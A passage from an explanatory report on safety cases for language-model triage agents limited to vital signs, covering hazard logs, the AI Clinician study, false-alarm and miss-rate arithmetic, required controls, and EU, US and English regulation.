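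Few of the studies in the review reported how a system performed at a particular cut-off, so Ashour and El-Banna used a model to estimate the effects in practice. They projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. Those figures depend on assumed cut-offs and rates of illness, and nobody has observed them in patients. They conclude that a good AUROC does not establish that a system improves outcomes or is ready for use.

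None of the trials described above tested a language-model agent limited to vital signs. The algorithms in the Tanzanian trials and the sorting rules in TIM-HF2 follow fixed instructions, while DeepCARS and the system at the three US departments are specialised prediction models. Gabrielli and colleagues tested their agent, Vivaldi, on past data, as Kim and colleagues did with Sentinel, so neither agent's answers affected anyone's care.

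## The safety case for and against triage without tests

Without a trial of a language-model agent limited to vital signs, a hospital considering one has to argue from indirect evidence that it is safe. Engineers in dangerous industries, such as railways and nuclear power, make this kind of argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

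### How a safety case works

A safety case has five main parts:

- Claim: what the makers say the system can do safely.
- Context: the patients, staff, equipment and setting that the claim covers.
- Argument: the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.
- Evidence: test results, trials and records of past incidents.
- Hazard log: a list of the ways the system could hurt someone, with the control for each.

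Researchers can test the claim that "fewer than one in 1,000 patients whom this agent tells to wait will die within a week", unlike the vaguer claim that "this agent is safe". The setting matters just as much, because evidence from an emergency department, where a doctor is nearby, does not support the same claim about people at home.

Work on the hazard log continues after the system goes into use. In *Clinical Safety*, NHS England asks suppliers for a log that records how each hazard is detected, evaluated for risk, mitigated and monitored.

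### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is an experimental program that suggests doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis in intensive care. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the program was trained on the records of 17,083 patients in Boston. It learned from these records which doses tended to precede survival to 90 days. For each four-hour block of a patient's stay, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment.

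*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) examines the program with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method that links each way the whole system could harm a patient to a requirement for the machine-learning part. Doctors disagree about the best doses in sepsis, so the researchers defined four clearly dangerous decisions instead of correct doses, and counted how often clinicians had made those decisions in the records.

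| Hazardous decision | Times it could have occurred | Times clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no treatment for very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| The maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure is high | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluids when blood pressure and pressure in the large veins are both low | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| The maximum fluid dose despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

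Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079. After researchers retrained the program with a penalty for each hazardous decision, it recommended 18,929, which was 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

This evidence supports the narrow claim that, for adults with sepsis in intensive care, the retrained program recommends these four kinds of dangerous dose less often than clinicians gave them. Festor and colleagues argue that severe underdosing and overdosing are the main ways such a program could cause harm. Alongside the evidence, they also recorded doubts about each hazard, such as the lack of an agreed cut-off for low blood pressure.

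The program still makes nearly 19,000 recommendations that its own developers call hazardous, so doing better than clinicians is a weak standard. The comparison may also be unfair to the clinicians. The patients whose low blood pressure they left untreated tended to have low lactate and less organ failure, and Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have tolerated the low pressure because these patients were otherwise fairly well. The definition of the hazard uses only blood pressure and dose, so it counts leaving low pressure untreated as hazardous even when blood results are reassuring. A triage study that defines hazards by vital signs alone would have the same fault, and would also miss dangerous decisions about patients with normal vital signs.

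Festor and colleagues describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient. They did not measure what happened to patients who received the recommended doses, or test the program on a ward.

### An agent that can only raise urgency

The safest way to use a triage agent is to add it to existing triage and let it raise a patient's priority but never lower it. The safety case would be that very ill patients get treatment sooner, and that this prevents more harm than the delay to everyone else causes.

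Nobody has blood results in the first minutes of a visit, so the patient loses nothing when the agent works without them. No patient receives a less urgent triage level than the nurse would have given. When the agent is right, the patient also reaches a clinician who can order the missing tests. An agent that notices fast breathing in someone with diabetic ketoacidosis does not have to diagnose the condition, because a blood test will identify it within the hour.

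The drawback is false alarms. In Sheffield, a NEWS2 score above 4 flagged 85 patients who needed time-critical treatment and about 245 who did not. At the same rates, a department with 200 patients a day would have about four correct alarms and 12 false ones. If each false alarm took 20 minutes of a nurse's time, the department would lose four hours of nursing time a day. Other systems have done worse. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program for hospital records, found 33% of sepsis cases in an independent test, and that only 12% of its alarms were correct, or about seven false alarms for every correct one.

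Supporters can answer that false alarms are acceptable when staff act on the correct ones. The same article describes a study of TREWS, another sepsis alert, that covered more than 590,000 hospital encounters. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when nobody addressed it. However, this comparison has the same weakness as the one in the DeepCARS study.

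A subtler objection is that staff may take the absence of an alarm as a sign that the patient is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. This bias includes failing to act because the system gave no prompt, and it gets worse when there is little time to think.

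An agent that flags urgent patients could make a nurse less careful with the patients it does not flag, which could cancel its benefit. Suppose that, of the patients who need urgent care, a nurse working alone recognises 80% and an agent flags 50%. If the nurse stays as careful as before and their errors are independent, together they find 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90%. If the nurse relaxes and recognises only 60% of the urgent patients the agent has not flagged, they find 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%, the same as the nurse alone. Any further loss of attention makes triage worse than it was without the agent. Even with a careful nurse, the real gain would probably be smaller than 10 percentage points, because both rely partly on the same vital signs and will tend to miss the same patients.

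A hospital can reduce the problem by having nurses record their own triage level before they see the agent's. But after a few months, a nurse may come to expect the agent to catch mistakes and choose their own level less carefully.

The agent's miss rate doesn't have to be very low for this use, because nurses still use their own judgement. But the use still needs a trial that randomly assigns departments or shifts to work with or without the agent. The researchers would need to measure how soon critically ill patients got treatment, how long everyone else waited, and whether nurses missed more of the patients the agent did not flag.

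### An agent that ranks a queue

When an agent moves one patient up a waiting list, others wait longer. To argue that the agent is safe, its makers would have to claim that dangerous delays are no more common than when a nurse decides the order.

Patients have to be put in order before test results exist. The nurses who do this now have no blood results either, and they often choose the wrong Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level. Every patient in the queue will eventually see a clinician, so a mistake delays care but does not deny it.

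The delay itself endangers some patients. If a department sees six patients an hour, someone who falls from fifth place to 25th waits an extra three hours and 20 minutes. A woman with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy could bleed to death in that time. The promise that a clinician will see everyone also offers little protection if doctors call the next name on the list, because nobody examines the people at the bottom until their turn comes.

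A nurse has more information than the agent because the nurse can also examine the patient. The fair comparison is therefore between a nurse who uses the agent and a nurse who works without it. An agent that replaces the nurse has to do better than the nurse despite having less information.

Staff do not always defer to software. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* describes five clinicians who were sceptical of AI advice on routine steps in a sepsis case. But they were considering one patient without time pressure, and five people are too few to show what nurses would do with 40 patients waiting.

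Designers can limit the harm from a low rank by making it temporary. For example, the department could set a maximum wait, repeat the vital signs every 30 minutes, and let any member of staff move a patient up without giving a reason. Designers could also let the agent order patients only within the triage level the nurse chose, so that it never places a level 2 patient behind a level 3 patient. These measures protect patients who deteriorate visibly, but they do less for a patient with high potassium, which can become dangerous without visible signs.

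To support this use, researchers would have to follow the patients whom the agent ranked low and count how many later died or needed intensive care or emergency surgery. They should also compare the time to treatment for each dangerous disease, since the average wait could fall even if people with heart attacks waited longer. A vote by clinicians who see only the vital signs could not replace this follow-up.

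### An agent that sends people home

Advising someone to stay at home is the most dangerous use because a mistake can prevent the test that would have revealed it. It also offers the most to people who have no nurse or doctor to ask. A person with a fever at two in the morning must decide alone whether to go to a hospital, and most people in that position do not have an emergency. Where serious illness is rare, normal vital signs can be enough to justify staying at home, as in the earlier clinic example.

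Whether an agent is better than no advice depends on what people would otherwise do. In the hypothetical example below, 20 of 1,000 users have an urgent illness. Without advice, 12 of those 20 would go to hospital, as would 300 of the 980 who are not urgently ill. The agent has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%, everyone follows its advice, and its errors are unrelated to what people would have done on their own.

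| Who goes to hospital | No agent | Agent advises going or waiting | Agent only advises going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgently ill people (of 20) | 12 | 14 | 17.6 |
| Other people (of 980) | 300 | 196 | 436 |

Compared with no agent, the agent that can advise waiting sends two more ill people to hospital and avoids 104 unnecessary visits. This is the best argument for letting an agent reassure people, but it depends on the assumption that only 12 of the 20 ill people would have gone by themselves. If 16 would have gone, the agent reduces the number who reach hospital from 16 to 14. Such an agent helps more ill people reach care only if its sensitivity is higher than the share of ill people who would have gone anyway.

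The totals also show only the net effect of the agent's advice. In the original example, the agent persuades 5.6 ill people to seek care who would have stayed at home, but it persuades 3.6 others to stay at home who would have sought care and been safer without it.

Restricting the agent to raising urgency avoids that harm. It either tells someone to go to hospital or gives no advice. In the example, this gets 3.6 more ill people to hospital than the agent that can also advise waiting, but it also causes 240 more unnecessary visits, or about 67 for each extra ill person. A health service that considers a missed emergency more than 67 times as bad as an unnecessary visit should prefer the restricted agent. The advantage shrinks if people take the agent's silence to mean they are well.

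ChatGPT Health's answers about ketoacidosis showed that false reassurance is a real risk. One safeguard is to tell people when to check again and which symptoms should bring them back, which works for illnesses that get worse slowly and noticeably. Another is to use score bounds, like those Vera Zúñiga tested, so that the agent reassures someone only when no possible test result would change the advice. But few patients with chest pain would qualify without a troponin result.

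An agent that refuses to reassure anyone also does harm. Unnecessary visits fill emergency departments, so sick people wait longer. In a remote area, a family may spend a month's income to reach a hospital that finds nothing wrong. The case for advising people to wait is therefore strongest where a hospital is hard to reach and serious illness is rare. Even there, the agent's makers need good evidence of how many emergencies it misses.

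### How many emergencies a test needs

Sentinel, the home-monitoring agent, found 23 of the 24 emergencies in its evaluation, or 95.8%. Because the sample is small, this result is compatible with a wide range of true detection rates. The exact 95% confidence interval excludes low rates that would produce 23 or more detections in 24 emergencies less than 2.5% of the time, and high rates that would produce 23 or fewer less than 2.5% of the time.

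- Lower limit L: 24 × L²³ × (1 − L) + L²⁴ = 0.025, so L = 0.789
- Upper limit U: 1 − U²⁴ = 0.025, so U = 0.999

The agent's true detection rate for emergencies could therefore be from about 79% to 99.9%. About 5% of the readings with an agreed level were emergencies. At that frequency, the agent would miss between one and 108 emergencies in every 10,000 readings.

If an agent misses none of the emergencies in a test, the rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high its miss rate could still be. With a true miss rate m, the chance of finding all of n emergencies is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

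m ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show with one-sided 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%, an agent must identify 299 consecutive emergencies. The stricter two-sided method used for Sentinel's interval would require 368.

A good agent could easily fail such a test. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, it would have only a 22% chance of finding all 299, and even with a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 74%. A sensible plan uses a larger sample and allows a few misses, and the researchers must set that limit before they start.

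| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Emergencies are rare, so a study would need many patients to find enough of them. In Sheffield, 4.1% of patients needed time-critical treatment, so finding 300 who did would take about 7,300 similar patients. Reaching the same standard for potassium disorders alone would take about 120,000, since only ten of the 3,990 Sheffield patients needed intravenous treatment for one. Researchers could save time by searching old records for patients with a dangerous potassium result and giving the agent only the readings from before the test. This would still leave out people whose potassium nobody measured.

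The 300 emergencies should come from different patients. Sentinel's 500 readings came from 340 people, and an agent that correctly interprets one patient's unusual heart rhythm may get several of that patient's readings right for the same reason. The researchers must also include every eligible case in order, because a hand-picked set may contain mostly obvious emergencies.

A study can undercount an agent's misses when people drop out. Suppose an agent tells 3,000 people to wait, and researchers trace 2,850 of them and find no deaths. By the rule of three, the death rate is probably below about 0.11%. But if four of the 150 untraced people had died, the rate among all 3,000 would be 0.13%. Researchers should therefore check death registers and hospital records instead of relying on a survey.

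Developers now replace language models every few months, and each new version needs to be tested again because a change that improves average accuracy could make the model worse at recognising one disease. Rerunning the stored cases takes little time, but developers who adjust the agent after each run will gradually fit it to those cases, so they also need new cases.

### Required controls

The calculations assume that somebody acts on the agent's advice and finds out what happened. At a minimum, any of the three uses needs these controls:

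- A route to testing. The agent's advice should name a place that can do the test, a time limit and a person responsible. Without these, a warning may achieve little, as in the oximeter trial in India and Tanzania.
- Explicit unknowns. The answer should name each missing result that could change the triage level. The FDA recommends that decision software tell clinicians about missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.
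- Repeat readings. Staff or a device should measure the vital signs again at set intervals, and always before someone leaves.
- A list of undetectable diseases. It should include heart attack, pulmonary embolism, early bleeding from an ectopic pregnancy, ketoacidosis, salt disorders and carbon monoxide poisoning. For each, the list should give a question or bedside test that could help, such as an ECG, a glucose meter or a urine pregnancy test.
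- Outcome follow-up. The hospital should check later admissions and deaths among all patients, including those whom the agent judged to be well.

The right control for a hazard depends on how staff use the agent. The table shows an example hazard log entry for a patient with dangerously high potassium but normal vital signs.

| | Raises urgency only | Ranks a queue | Sends people home |
|---|---|---|---|
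| How the agent could cause harm | The nurse takes the lack of an alarm as reassurance | The patient waits longer for a blood test | The patient never has a blood test |
| Control | The nurse records a level first | An early ECG for anyone with kidney disease, and a maximum wait | No advice to wait for anyone with kidney disease or on drugs that raise potassium |
| Evidence to collect | Cases that nurses miss with and without the agent | Waiting times of patients whose later potassium result was dangerous | Admissions and deaths after advice to wait |
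| Remaining risk | That of ordinary triage, if nurses stay as careful | The heart stops before the test | The patient has no known risk factor |

The last row matters because a control rarely removes a hazard. People without known kidney disease can also develop high potassium, and a rule based on medical history will not protect them. The makers and the hospital have to decide whether they can accept that risk, and record who made the decision.

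### European Union law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. The list in Annex III, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that ranks emergency calls. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the duties include risk management, registration and independent conformity assessments, which check whether a system meets the rules.

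These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act. The starting date for Annex III systems is now 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

A medical product can also count as high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to assess it and the AI is the product or one of its safety components. The duties under this rule start in 2028.

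The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the Annex III list. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* explains that, under the draft, several AI systems that form part of a larger one may count as a single system. If one module does triage, the whole system is high-risk. Confining triage to the doctor agent would therefore not exempt a team of agents like Vivaldi from the duties for high-risk systems. It is less clear whether an agent that reads home measurements from people with chronic illnesses does "emergency" triage.

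### US law

In the United States, the main question is whether software counts as a medical device, which brings it under FDA oversight. The law exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria, and the FDA explained how it interprets them in guidance of 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding. To be exempt, software must:

- not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring device
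- use ordinary medical information about the patient
- make recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement
- let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently

A "pattern" means several measurements in sequence, such as hourly readings. Routine vital signs from a single visit generally do not form one. The table applies the FDA's examples and statements to software like the systems described in earlier sections.

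| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and blood results for a clinician to review | Outside active regulation if it meets the other conditions |
| Uses hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate to warn of deterioration | Device |
| Uses daily home readings to predict a hospital stay for heart failure | Device |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device |
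| Gives recommendations to patients or carers | Device |

An agent that assigns triage levels in an emergency department would probably count as a medical device even if it used only one set of vital signs. The FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for advice on an urgent decision, so such software fails the last criterion for non-device software. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the FDA did not define "time-critical" or set a new policy for symptom checkers that patients use.

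Repeat readings make an agent safer, but they can also count as a pattern, which removes the agent's exemption from FDA oversight. A developer who wanted to avoid that oversight would have a reason to use a single set of readings, even though this is less safe for patients.

The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate language models in medical devices. Its August 2026 discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The comment period ended on 19 October. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asked whether agents' multi-step action, use of outside tools and fewer chances for human review call for extra evaluation or oversight. The paper also proposes a matrix for rating risk, but Covington's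 *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) objects that it is unclear how the matrix relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

### England's clinical safety standards

England is unusual in explicitly asking for a safety case. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and its companion, DCB0160, to the organisations that use the software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must manage clinical risks in proportion to the danger, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The main documents are a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. Manufacturers must share that report with hospitals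 that ask for it, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service.

Official descriptions of the standard's legal force differ. The service's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, says compliance is legally required. NHS England says that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current standards, which is a weaker duty than compliance. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a stronger duty that also covers software suppliers, and NHS England expects to use those powers when it revises the standards.

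The current version of DCB0129 dates from 2018, before hospitals had language-model agents. NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers in 2025, and all of them identified gaps, including in the governance of AI. They also asked for stronger monitoring after a system goes into use. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for the public consultation on the revision.
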